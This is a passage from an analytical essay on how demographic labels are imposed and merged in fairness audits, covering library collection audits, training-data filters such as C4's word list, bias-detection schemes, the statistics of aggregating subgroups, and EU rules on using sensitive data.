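One vendor tagged *What Really Happened in Wuhan* (2021), a book by the Australian journalist Sharri Markson about the origins of COVID-19, as "Asian Interest". Its BISAC codes cover contagious diseases, geopolitics, conspiracy theories and travel in China, and the travel code may well have triggered the tag. The book is about events in an Asian city, but a library looking for books that represent its Asian readers would be unlikely to start with it. Vendors often say that they leave out books with harmful portrayals. Subject codes alone can't identify such portrayals, so this promise depends on staff checks that customers cannot inspect.

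Others complained that the categories were too broad. A librarian who serves a Tribal Nation objected that vendors treat a book about Cherokee life as relevant to the Mandan people of North Dakota. A library's total under a single "Indigenous" label can rise even if it holds nothing about the local nation. A survey respondent compared the label to putting all "European" books under one heading. Another respondent said an audit had neglected a huge collection of African literature, and several found the recommendations superficial. One librarian who wanted Indigenous and Middle Eastern nonfiction got mostly cookbooks, and another asked why a vendor had put books about basketball only under "Black interest".

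In an example Baker & Taylor gives of its matching rules, a title with the heading "Cooking, Middle Eastern; Arab American" is assigned to "Middle Eastern & North African". The rule is reasonable for a single book, but if publishers produce many cookbooks about a group and few histories or novels, the category can end up mostly cookbooks.

A library in a Massachusetts suburb with a large and growing Bengali population did its own audit because no vendor's audit could count Bengali books. Baker & Taylor later added a "South Asian" subcategory that includes them. This was an improvement, but the library still could not tell from the count whether it had any Bengali books, since the subcategory also includes books about Indians and Pakistanis. Bengali residents had no direct way to ask for a category of their own, and would have had to persuade the library, which would then have had to persuade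 its vendor.

Labels can be useful even when they are too broad. In American Libraries' *Building Diverse Collections* (2023), Andrea Stark, who directs a small library in Maine, describes using Diverse BookFinder, a free non-profit tool for picture books. It compared her collection with its database and showed "more chasms than gaps". The library is an hour from the home of the Penobscot Nation, and Stark used the results to choose stories about Native American children, families and leaders. She doesn't say how many of these stories are about the Penobscot, but the library presumably has more for Penobscot children than it had before.

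### What librarians thought of the audits

Most of the librarians whom Walsh and colleagues surveyed thought the commercial audits did at least part of their job.

| Opinion of commercial audits | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat or very effective at quick, large-scale results | 70 | 90% |
| Effective at producing evidence for stakeholders | 64 | 82% |
| Not too or not at all effective at responding to community needs | 32 | 41% |
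| Less or much less trustworthy than audits by staff | 36 | 40% |
| Somewhat or very concerned about a conflict of interest | 50 | 50% |

The percentages are based on different numbers of respondents, which work out to about 78 for the first three, about 90 for the fourth, and nearly everyone for the last. Only 40 respondents reported that their library used a commercial audit, so many of these ratings probably reflect what people had heard about the products rather than their own experience.

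The appeal is clearer from the interviews. One librarian said the staff would never have had time to go through even part of the collection by hand. Another used the comparison with other libraries to answer critics who thought the collection was politically extreme. Standard categories are much more persuasive for this purpose than a label written for one town. Librarians, administrators and hostile campaigners can all use the same chart for their own ends, rather as Bowker and Star's boundary objects serve several communities at once.

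The librarians can consistently criticize the categories and approve of the speed, since an audit can be fast and still count the wrong thing. But a library with no staff to spare may have to choose between a crude count and none, so I would not expect many libraries to give up the audits over the label "Indigenous".

### The business of filling gaps

Vendors who find gaps in a collection usually recommend books from their own stock to fill them. Ingram supplies shopping lists ranked by how well the titles sell to libraries. After three commercial audits in 2023, the Seattle Public Library acquired about 1,500 new titles in nearly 4,700 copies. The audits are cheap compared with the books. Ingram charged $4,200 for all age groups, and OverDrive and Baker & Taylor included theirs in larger subscriptions.

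A seller in this position has an incentive to define categories so that libraries appear to need more books, though Walsh and colleagues report no case of a vendor doing so. The more immediate effect is on recommendations, because Ingram's list includes only books that Ingram sells. Samantha Hodge of Kent District Library in Michigan, who praised Ingram's service in American Libraries, also noticed that it missed some self-published and independent titles, as well as older books whose reprints had new ISBNs. Small presses and self-publishing may matter most to communities that large publishers neglect.

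Customers do not always know who owns the tools. One survey respondent saw no conflict of interest in collectionHQ because it "does not sell books", but its owner at the time, Baker & Taylor, was a book distributor.

American Libraries' *Baker & Taylor to Cease Operations* (2025) reports that Baker & Taylor sold collectionHQ to Valsoft, a group of software companies, in June 2025. Baker & Taylor, in business since 1828, began to close that October after a planned sale of the rest of the business fell through. It had worked with more than 5,000 American libraries, according to MPR News' *A 200-year-old book distributor is closing* (2026). The mistaken respondent would be closer to the truth today, because the audit tool no longer belongs to a distributor.

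Even after the sale, the labels rely partly on Baker & Taylor, whose librarians' reviews were one of their five sources. Unless someone else takes over this work, the labels will gradually go out of date. The closure also left libraries with fewer suppliers. EveryLibrary's *Libraries Struggle Following Baker & Taylor Collapse*, a May 2026 article by a group that campaigns for libraries, describes Ingram and Amazon moving to replace it and librarians' fear of depending on a single company. School Library Journal's *Follett and Mackin Expand to Public Libraries* covers two more suppliers, which had mainly served schools. Ingram, Follett and Mackin have all sold their own diversity audits, so a library that changes its bookseller may also get a new set of categories.

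### Labels that decide what a model reads

Developers of language models have the same problem as the libraries, on a much larger scale. Nobody can read the billions of web pages in a training set, so developers label the pages automatically and use the labels to filter, balance or audit the text.

The best-known example of filtering is C4, a large collection of English web pages that researchers at Google built in 2019 to train a language model called T5. They discarded every page that contained any word from a public list of "dirty" and "obscene" words. Employees of Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs, had compiled the list to keep such words out of the company's search suggestions.

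Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without this filter and found that it had removed about 30 million pages. They grouped a sample of 100,000 removed pages by vocabulary, and only about 31% belonged to groups that were mainly sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The filter was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. They read 50 removed pages that mentioned "gay" and judged 36% to be neither offensive nor sexual. For 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian", the figure was 22%.

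The filter also removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6% of those in White-aligned English. These dialect labels were also inferred, by a statistical model that other researchers had trained on tweets and census data about the places where people posted them. Dodge and colleagues therefore had to use one set of imposed labels to show the effects of another, and the labels they used depended partly on the census categories discussed above.

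A word list written for search suggestions thus partly determined whose writing a language model learned from. Shutterstock's employees had no reason to foresee this, and Google's researchers probably thought they were removing pornography. The filter disproportionately affected gay and Black writers without anyone having to label them as gay or Black.

### Topic schemes for balancing

Newer methods often adjust how much of each kind of text a model is trained on. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built WebOrganizer, which sorts web pages into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats such as tutorials and news articles. The researchers wrote the categories. A large language model then labelled a sample of pages, and a much smaller model learned from those labels to sort the rest. The researchers used the results to search for a mixture of topics that would improve a model's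 scores on standard tests of knowledge and common sense.

The topics include "Religion", "Politics", "Food & Dining" and "Travel", but none is a group of people. Each page gets one topic, so the Arab American recipes that Baker & Taylor counts as Middle Eastern would most likely go under "Food & Dining". This avoids the error of labeling the Wuhan book "Asian Interest". But a developer who finds that food pages add little to test scores might cut their share by half. If much of the text about Arab American life is about food, the model will then be trained on less text about that life, and counts by topic won't show the loss. To detect it, the developer has to add demographic labels and accept the problems that come with them.

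### Word lists written with a language model

Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) add such labels with word lists in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*. They give each demographic group a list of words that clearly refer to it, then search for those words to measure how well the text represents the group. The lists also help correct an imbalance, since a program can copy a sentence about "him" and change it to "her".

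Researchers used to write these lists by hand, and Görge and colleagues point out odd entries in earlier ones, such as "nurse" as a word for women and "cow" and "bull" as words for human genders. Görge and colleagues have a language model help generate the words, with rules, examples and checks to keep its own biases out. But the model fills in lists for groups that people have already chosen, in this case two genders, three age bands and five religions (Buddhism, Christianity, Hinduism, Islam and Judaism).

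Görge and colleagues explain these choices more fully than most of the papers Abdu and colleagues examined. They wanted to cover most people with few categories, and they used two genders for practicality and comparability with earlier work, while recognising that non-binary people exist. They say the religions are the five with the most members, but by most estimates there are more Sikhs in the world than Jews. Judaism is a sensible choice in a study of prejudice, but the stated rule would have produced a different list, which readers can check because Görge and colleagues published it.

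A tool's purpose affects which groups it lists. The religious subcategories in Baker & Taylor's library audit include atheists and agnostics but not Christians, because the tool looks for neglected subjects. Görge and colleagues include Christians but have no list for people without a religion, so their measure of balance leaves out a large part of humanity. Users can easily extend their method to other groups, such as Sikhs or atheists, but these groups are counted only if someone with the software decides to add them.

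It is also unclear how much such corrections help. When Görge and colleagues trained several models further on the corrected text, the models did not consistently do better on bias tests.

### Nine categories for detecting bias

In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can find hostile or stereotyped passages in text like that used for training, and identify whom the passages target. They classify targets along nine axes: gender identity, sexual orientation, disability, age, race or ethnicity, nationality, religion, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. They took these axes mainly from anti-discrimination law in the United States and Europe, though socioeconomic status and physical appearance are legally protected in fewer places, such as France and Berlin.

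To build the test, Majumdar and colleagues combined 46,781 examples from 12 existing datasets. BBQ, whose categories came largely from American employment law, supplied 7,843 of them, or 17%. The datasets classified some groups differently, so the researchers wrote rules to relabel them. One dataset had classified hostility to Arabs as race and another as religion, and the new rules count it as race. Hostility to Jews counts as both race and religion. Hostility to "Chinese" or "Mexican" people counts as nationality, while hostility to "Asians" or "Hispanics" counts as race. The researchers left out examples whose labels did not fit the scheme, such as "victim".

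These rules are consistent and each has a published reason, but they can still misdescribe a case. Someone who abuses a Chinese American as "Chinese" is probably targeting their race rather than their nationality, yet the rule classifies the abuse under nationality. This makes the race total too low and the nationality total too high. The library audit made the opposite error with the Wuhan book when it treated a heading for a country as a label for a people.

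The labels matter beyond this test because a developer can train a detector on them and run it over a whole training set. Majumdar and colleagues found that small models trained for the task worked well and could handle large amounts of text, but were less reliable for some groups and for passages that targeted several groups at once. Filtering text with such a detector would remove hostility towards some people more thoroughly than towards others.

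### Who can undo a label

The table puts Bowker and Star's questions to the five cases.

| Case | Who imposes the label | Who can remove it | Is the effect reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library audits | A vendor's staff and software | The vendor and, in Baker & Taylor's tool, the library | Usually, unless the library has copied the label elsewhere |
| C4 word list | Google's researchers, with Shutterstock's list | Anyone able to rebuild the collection | Not in a model already trained |
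| WebOrganizer | Researchers and two language models | Anyone who relabels the pages | Only before training |
| Generated word lists | Researchers and a language model | Whoever runs the software | Only before training, if the original text survives |
| Nine-axis scheme | Researchers' rules, applied to earlier labels | Whoever edits the rules | Only before a detector or filter uses them |

In all five cases somebody else imposes the label. Self-description would not easily fix this, because no single person could speak for a web page about a community. Books have authors who could be asked, but when some librarians tried to identify books whose authors share a marginalised identity with their main characters, critics objected on privacy grounds that an author should not have to disclose a disability or sexual orientation so that a library can count a novel.

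The cases differ more in who can remove a label. *Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Analysis*, a librarian's review of Baker & Taylor's tool in Library Journal, explains that staff can switch a title from "include" to "exclude" under any topic, for instance because it stereotypes the group. Walsh and colleagues add that if enough libraries do this, the title is excluded for all of them. Libraries can also add their own labels to books. These options give librarians real control, but give none directly to authors or readers.

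Labels are harder to remove once they have been copied. Kent District Library put Ingram's labels into its own catalogue records so that readers could search by them. This made the labels more useful, but if Ingram later corrects one, the catalogue will not change unless somebody at the library transfers the correction. The same thing happens when researchers reuse labels from an old dataset, as Majumdar and colleagues did. They could rewrite the labels in their own copy, but anyone who downloads the original still gets the old ones.

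Commercial ownership is a poor guide to how much outsiders can check. OverDrive, a company, discloses its subject codes, while a university team may publish a dataset without explaining its labels. Publication isn't sufficient either. The word list used to filter C4 was public from the start, but Dodge and colleagues didn't report in detail what it had removed until two years later.

The effects of a wrong label are much harder to reverse once a model has been trained. A librarian who finds the Wuhan book under "Asian Interest" can exclude it, and the next report will be correct. If a filter wrongly removes pages by gay writers from a training set, restoring the pages does not change models already trained without them. The developer has to retrain those models or add the missing text later, and the writers cannot ask for this because no one told them that a label had excluded them.

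## What flattening means and what coarse labels hide

The word "flattening" can refer to three problems in a fairness audit. A label may merge people who are unlike each other, as "Indigenous" merged the Cherokee and the Mandan in the library audits. An auditor may treat race as a fixed attribute, like blood type, although it depends on how other people and institutions treat a person. Or a model may portray the members of a group as more alike than they are, whatever labels the auditor uses. More detailed labels can fix the first problem but do little about the other two.

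### A gap inside an average

Suppose an auditor finds that a speech recogniser fails for 8% of people labelled "Asian" and 8% of a comparison group, and reports no gap. If 80% of the Asian group are East Asian, with an error rate of 5%, and 20% are South Asian, with an error rate of 20%, the average is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. South Asian users face two and a half times the comparison group's error rate, but the lower rate for East Asian users offsets this in the average.

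The law of total variance shows how much the average leaves out. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the law splits it into a part within subgroups and a part between them:

Var(*X*) = E[Var(*X* | *S*)] + Var(E[*X* | *S*])

Here *X* is 1 if the recogniser fails for a person and 0 if it doesn't, *S* is the person's subgroup, and E means the average. A quantity that is always 0 or 1 has variance *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its mean.

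| Part | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Within subgroups | 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 × 0.80 | 0.0700 |
| Between subgroups | 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.08)² + 0.2 × (0.20 − 0.08)² | 0.0036 |
| Total | 0.08 × 0.92 | 0.0736 |

The square root of 0.0036 is 0.06, so the subgroups' error rates typically lie six percentage points from the average. The auditor can't work this out without knowing each user's subgroup, because the group's overall results would look the same if every Asian user faced the same 8% risk. The total variance would still be 0.0736, but all of it would lie within the subgroups.

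The average also depends on the mix of people tested. If South Asians make up a share *w* of the Asian group, the group's error rate is 5 + 15*w* per cent, which is 8% when they are a fifth of the group and 12.5% when they are half. The same recogniser could therefore pass an audit in one city and fail it in another where South Asians make up more of the group.

### Merging labels in a representation audit

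Representation audits have a similar problem, because an excess under one label can offset a shortage under another. Suppose an auditor compares a model's outputs with a reference population:

| Label | Outputs | Reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Black | 25% | 15% | +10 |
| Asian | 5% | 10% | −5 |
| Latino | 10% | 15% | −5 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares. Here it is (0 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.10, so a tenth of the outputs would have to move to another label to match the reference. If the auditor merges the last three labels into "non-White", the outputs and the reference both have 40% under that label, and the distance is 0.

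Merging labels can never raise this distance. If two labels have differences *d*₁ and *d*₂, they contribute |*d*₁| + |*d*₂| to the sum before the merger and |*d*₁ + *d*₂| afterwards, which is never larger. The other labels' contributions do not change. Any merger can be done two labels at a time, so the result holds for all mergers. The distance stays the same if *d*₁ and *d*₂ have the same sign. Merging "Asian" with "Latino" in the table would leave the distance at 0.10, because the model underrepresents both.

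Passing an audit that uses coarse labels is therefore weak evidence of good representation, but a gap found with those labels will remain under any finer breakdown. In Lee and colleagues' audit of doctor images, the distance between the pictures and the workforce is about 0.25 with their five race labels and 0.19 with only White and non-White. Separating East Asian from South Asian doctors could raise the 0.25 but couldn't lower it. Similarly, if a group's average error rate is three points above the comparison group's, at least one of its subgroups must have a rate at least three points above the comparison group's.

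This reasoning assumes the labels are accurate. If raters mistake Latino faces for White ones, they can create an excess of White faces that the model did not produce, and splitting "White" into smaller groups won't remove it.

Sampling noise also increases the measured distance more when labels are finer. Even if a model matched its reference exactly, a sample of 100 outputs would show an average distance of about 0.07 with four equally common labels and about 0.17 with 20. An auditor who adds labels and finds a larger distance should check whether it exceeds what chance would produce with that many labels.

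### What finer labels have revealed

*Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) looks for hidden gaps of this kind in 418,000 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department. Patients could describe themselves with a broad label such as "Asian" or a specific one such as "Asian - Chinese". The paper compares the performance of five risk scores across four broad groups and 26 specific ones. The scores predict whether a patient will be admitted to hospital, will die or need intensive care, or will return within three days.

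For the three scores that used machine learning, Movva and colleagues made 12 comparisons, one for each combination of an outcome and a performance measure. In nine, performance varied more among the specific groups inside a broad group than among the broad groups themselves. Small groups produce noisier figures, which could have exaggerated this variation, so the researchers cut the broad groups' samples to about the size of the specific ones and recalculated. The result held in the same nine comparisons.

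One of the mergers looks odd because the hospital's scheme lists Brazilians under "White" but Colombians under "Hispanic/Latino". The models performed significantly worse for Brazilian patients than for White patients as a whole on all three outcomes. Only 820 of the roughly 126,000 White patients in the data were Brazilian, so their results barely affected the White average.

The study covers one hospital, and about 80% of its patients gave only a broad label. Some of the variation arose because certain groups needed hospital care less often, which can change several measures even when a score is well designed. Still, an auditor who compared only the four broad groups would have missed much of the variation.

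Later evidence is more mixed. Two studies broke down the results of PREVENT, the American Heart Association's formula for estimating the risk of heart disease. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* reports a ratio that equals 1 when predicted and actual risk agree on average. The ratio was 1.18 for Asian patients overall, but ranged from 1.04 for Southeast Asians to 1.39 for Koreans. For Pacific Islanders it was 0.86, an error in the opposite direction. A single ratio for the 1977 federal label "Asian or Pacific Islander" would have almost completely hidden this error, because Pacific Islanders made up about 7% of the combined group.

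However, *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations* found that predicted risk was close to actual risk in nearly all the Asian and Hispanic subgroups it examined. The two studies used different patients and different measures of accuracy, so both may be right. A finer breakdown can also confirm the result for the broader group.

Combining race with gender sometimes reveals more than subdividing race. British police use facial recognition to search the Police National Database about 25,000 times a month. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent evaluation identifies the software as Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports that, in some circumstances, its false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4%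 for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

These figures imply that women made up about 54% of the Black group in the test. If only 10% of the Black people the police searched for were women, the rate for the whole group would fall to about 1.35%, but the rate for Black women would still be 9.9%.

Biases can also run in opposite directions for men and women. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which five language models scored about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. Compared with equally qualified white men, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave Black women 0.38 points more, white women 0.22 more and Black men 0.30 less. If half the applicants of each race were women, an audit by race alone would show Black applicants only 0.07 points behind white ones, about a quarter of the penalty for Black men.

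*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested GPT-3.5 and 13 newer models on 24,024 pairs of résumés each. GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points, while nine of the newer models significantly favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. The paper reports the race gap and the gender gap separately, so a model with no overall race gap could still favour white men over Black men and Black women over white women. Because the résumés cover all four combinations of race and gender, the data could show whether any model does this.

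Sometimes breaking results down by both race and gender adds nothing. In a test described in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job-seekers and rated their interest in advertisements on a ten-point scale. When the advertisements used coded exclusionary language, the Black personas gave the lowest ratings, but the averages for Black women (6.80) and Black men (6.78) were nearly identical, so an audit by race alone would have described the result well enough.

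The missing distinction may not be demographic. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, then used an algorithm to sort the test images into 15 groups by their features and the model's predictions. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, a wider spread than across labels such as race, sex and age. The groups mostly reflected how staff took the image, for example from the front or the side, and whether it showed tubes or other devices.

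Part of the wider spread comes from the method, which sorts images partly by the model's answers and so tends to put the model's false alarms in the same group. The least accurate group consisted largely of images that the model had classified as showing enlarged hearts. The connection with image type is still useful, because a hospital can change how it takes X-rays more easily than who its patients are.

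### How small a group can be

Finer labels leave fewer people in each group, which makes each group's error rate less precise. If an auditor tests *n* people in a group and finds an error rate of *m*, the standard error is √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*), and the usual 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For a 20% error rate, the margin is about 5.5 percentage points with 200 people and about 16 points with 25.

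In the speech recogniser example, the auditor would need 1,000 Asian participants to include 200 South Asians. With only 125, the sample would include 25 South Asians, and the interval for their error rate would run from about 4% to 36%. The auditor could not rule out that South Asian users had the same 5% error rate as East Asian users.

As auditors combine attributes, the number of groups grows and each group gets smaller. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) show in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities produce 2,592 groups, even without age. A test of 100,000 people would have about 39 in each group if they were spread evenly. If an auditor ran a standard 5% significance test on every group, a perfectly fair system would still be wrongly flagged for about 130 of them.

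Some groups are too small for any test to show a disadvantage. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that when a system refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before the result is statistically significant. As a rough check, the probability that 35 applicants would all be refused by chance is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%.

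Ferrara and colleagues also show why a fixed limit on the gap works badly. On standard datasets about criminal defendants and incomes, a limit of ten percentage points flagged small groups whose gaps could easily be due to chance, but missed a smaller, statistically clear gap in a large group. They propose tests that adjust for each group's size.

Another proposal is to multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, so small groups count for less. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people fairness audits are supposed to protect. With a tolerance of 0.01, a model could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population and still pass. Developers would also have a reason not to collect more data on a small group, because a larger share of the data would give that group's gap more weight.

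They suggest deciding who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the minimum acceptable accuracy is 70%, and a system is right for 80% of the people tested from one group. An optimist passes the system unless the data show that its accuracy for the group is below 70%. A pessimist passes it only if the data show that its accuracy is above 70%. With 25 people, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit is about 67%, so only the optimist passes the system. With 200 people, the limit is about 75%, and both pass it. The pessimist's rule gives developers a reason to test more people from small groups.

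The burden of proof also matters in the British police case. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, the Home Office replied that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. That result is reassuring only if the tests included enough Black women to detect a difference.

Auditors can ease the problem by recording detail and merging groups later, as the federal standards already allow. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (2025) found large differences among Asian subgroups in introductory physics courses. It advises letting the sample size guide how far to merge, and warns that a subgroup's figure is still an average around which individuals vary.

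### Race as a fixed attribute

*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, by Alex Hanna and three colleagues at Google, describes a problem that more detailed labels cannot solve. They argue that race is a relation between people, institutions and histories, not a natural property of individuals. Governments created racial categories partly to decide who could become a citizen, own slaves or be enslaved, and people still gain or lose because of them. A fairness criterion usually records race as a variable with a few values and requires some rate to be equal across them, so it treats race no differently from a natural property such as blood type.

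Hanna and colleagues conclude that fairness criteria based on equalising a rate across groups treat oppressed groups as interchangeable. They call this a "flattened geography", following the geographer Katherine McKittrick. They argue that such criteria give an incomplete account of fairness because the algorithm treats everyone the same in a society that treats people differently.

The formulas are symmetrical, so a two-point gap in favour of white applicants is as large as a two-point gap in favour of Black applicants. Gao and colleagues consider both unfair because an employer should treat applicants equally regardless of race. Hanna and colleagues' argument implies that the gaps differ morally, since one adds to an existing disadvantage and the other reduces it. The disagreement is about whether fairness requires equal treatment now or should also take account of past and present inequality,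 so more data would not resolve it.

Their argument is strongest where discrimination has shaped the data. They cite a survey of 13 American jurisdictions with predictive policing. Nine had used data from periods when their police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. Suppose that 10% of people commit an offence in each of two neighbourhoods, but the police record offences by 8% of people in one and 4% in the other. A model that reproduced these records perfectly would flag people in the first neighbourhood at twice the rate, but it would pass any test for equal error rates because it would have no measured errors in either neighbourhood.

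A test for equal selection rates would detect the difference between 8% and 4%, so this objection doesn't defeat every group fairness criterion. But the test would also find a difference if people in the first neighbourhood really did commit more offences. To interpret the result, the auditor has to find out how the police produced the records, which is the kind of investigation Hanna and colleagues want.

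Statisticians have reached a related conclusion without using critical race theory. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups whose circumstances differ. For example, suppose half of one group have a 10% risk of illness and half have a 90% risk, while everyone in another group has a 50% risk. Even if a model estimates every person's risk exactly, the best yes-or-no predictions will be wrong for 10% of the first group and 50% of the second.

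Comparing error rates across groups therefore does not prove that a model is biased or that it is fair. Pfohl and colleagues recommend that auditors state their assumptions about what causes groups to differ and how people came to be in the data. They include group membership in their own diagrams but attribute differences in illness to unmeasured conditions that vary between groups, not directly to membership. This answers part of Hanna and colleagues' complaint, because it shows that an auditor can use a race variable without assuming that race itself makes people ill.

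A paired résumé test gives two applicants the same education and changes only the name. Some scholars whom Hanna and colleagues cite consider it nonsensical to imagine two people who are identical except for race, because race affects where people live, study and work. A model could pass the test and still select few Black applicants if it favours graduates of schools that admit few Black students. An auditor who relied on the test alone would therefore leave out much of what these scholars mean by race. New York's impact ratio could detect the disparity because it compares the outcomes of actual applicants, with all their differences. However, the city could not tell from the ratio alone whether the cause was the name, the school or something else.

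Hanna and colleagues still support reporting results by demographic group as a description, provided that researchers justify their categories and ask whether race is relevant to the system at all. They object mainly to treating equal numbers as the definition of fairness. They are less specific about what a developer should do with the results, beyond studying their causes and beginning with the injustices that the affected groups identify.

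Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes proposed that an algorithm derive race-like groups from patterns of segregation, so that developers could address racial inequality without reproducing the state's labels. Hanna and colleagues reject this proposal, arguing that people would still interpret the new groups as races and that groups based on segregation may not suit the study of employment or criminal justice. Their main objection is that people discriminate by the existing categories, so an auditor needs those categories to detect discrimination.

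In the X-ray study, Bissoto and colleagues' algorithm found larger gaps than the race labels did, but none of its 15 groups was significantly associated with being Black. Comparing patients by race label showed that the model caught 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients, against 47% overall, and raised more false alarms for them. A hospital that had replaced its race labels with the algorithm's groups would have missed these differences.

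## Assigning people to groups by definition, appearance or name

Bissoto and colleagues could compare X-ray results by race only because someone had already recorded each patient's race. Many auditors have no such record and must assign people to groups themselves. They may apply a definition, judge by appearance or guess from a name, and these methods can put the same person in different groups.

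### Definitions and typical cases

Bowker and Star distinguish Aristotelian categories from prototypical ones. An Aristotelian category has stated conditions, which a thing either meets or doesn't. Any polygon with three sides is a triangle, and no triangle is a better example than another. A prototypical category is based on a typical case. According to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, whose theory Bowker and Star use, people decide whether an object is a chair by judging whether it is enough like a good example they have in mind. The things they call chairs need not share any defining feature.

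Typical cases also differ between communities. When researchers asked for good examples of furniture, Americans named chairs and sofas, while Germans named beds and tables.

Bowker and Star found that working systems mix the two kinds of classification. The ICD has to look Aristotelian, because officials need to count every death under a code as the same sort of event. But the people who apply the codes often go by resemblance. A 1979 British survey found that general practitioners counted more conditions as diseases than hospital doctors did, and hospital doctors counted more than the public. Most people would call measles a disease but might call arthritis a "condition", although the ICD lists both. A busy doctor may also give a hard case a general "other" code to save time for living patients.

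The finished record does not show these judgements. Bowker and Star describe archaeology students who matched soil samples to a chart of standard colours. The students hesitated and negotiated, but nobody could tell from the code they wrote down how unsure they had been.

### How an audit mixes the two

The federal race categories are written as definitions. Under the 1997 standards, for example, an Asian person is someone with origins in the original peoples of the Far East, Southeast Asia or the Indian subcontinent. Lee and colleagues used a similar label for their generated images of doctors, which have no ancestry, so the raters could only judge whether a face looked Asian to them. The groups in the published table are therefore based on resemblance.

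Assigning people by definition and by appearance can give different results. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, give the example of people from Northeast India, who are South Asian by geography but may look East Asian to an observer. If an auditor follows the definition, the South Asian group includes faces that most observers would put in another group. Going by appearance would leave those people out, so the label would no longer mean what its name suggests. Officials under apartheid also switched between written rules and appearance when classifying people, with far worse consequences.

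### Why auditors rarely have self-descriptions

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) explain in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* why auditors of online advertising usually can't ask people which groups they belong to. Many platforms choose not to request demographic details at sign-up because of privacy concerns and the risk of misuse. Meta and LinkedIn have invited users to provide them, but outside auditors cannot see the answers. Auditors have therefore relied on public voter lists, and only a few American states include race in theirs.

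Asking people their race doesn't produce complete data either. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, used records of about 8.8 million voters in North Carolina, where the registration form asks about race. About 2.3 million of those voters, or 26%, had not reported their race.

The law is a further obstacle, especially in Europe, where the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The 2024 AI Act made an exception allowing providers of high-risk AI systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this exception to a new Article 4a and widened it. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the changes took effect on 27 July 2026.

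Article 4a also covers organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Union gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits, which can prevent some groups from getting services. A company may use sensitive data only exceptionally, where strictly necessary, and under these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
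- The company limits reuse of the data and protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

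In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked for the strict necessity test and a clearly limited scope, National Law Review reports.

These conditions make sense for privacy but complicate auditing. The exception applies to providers and deployers, and the ban on access by other parties seems to largely prevent independent auditors from working with the data directly. Deletion also makes it hard to repeat an audit on the same people. For systems outside the high-risk class, the article explicitly states that it creates no duty to look for bias, so a company that would rather not know about bias can still choose not to check for it.

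Labelling real people's faces raises a separate legal question. The AI Act defines a "biometric categorisation system" as one that assigns people to categories on the basis of biometric data, such as facial images (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act bans using such systems to infer an individual's race, but exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired image datasets. Generated faces don't depict real people, so auditors who label them largely avoid these problems.

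The rules may change again, because a separate proposal would amend the GDPR. The member states agreed on their position in October 2026, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page of reports from the German news site Netzpolitik. The proposal was not yet law in mid-November.

### Four datasets with the same labels

Auditors who lack self-descriptions often use photographs labelled by somebody else. Khan and Fu tested whether the labels meant the same thing in FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW, four collections of face images that researchers had used to study bias in face analysis. After Khan and Fu merged FairFace's "Southeast Asian" category with its "East Asian" one, all four collections had categories equivalent to Black, White, East Asian and South Asian.

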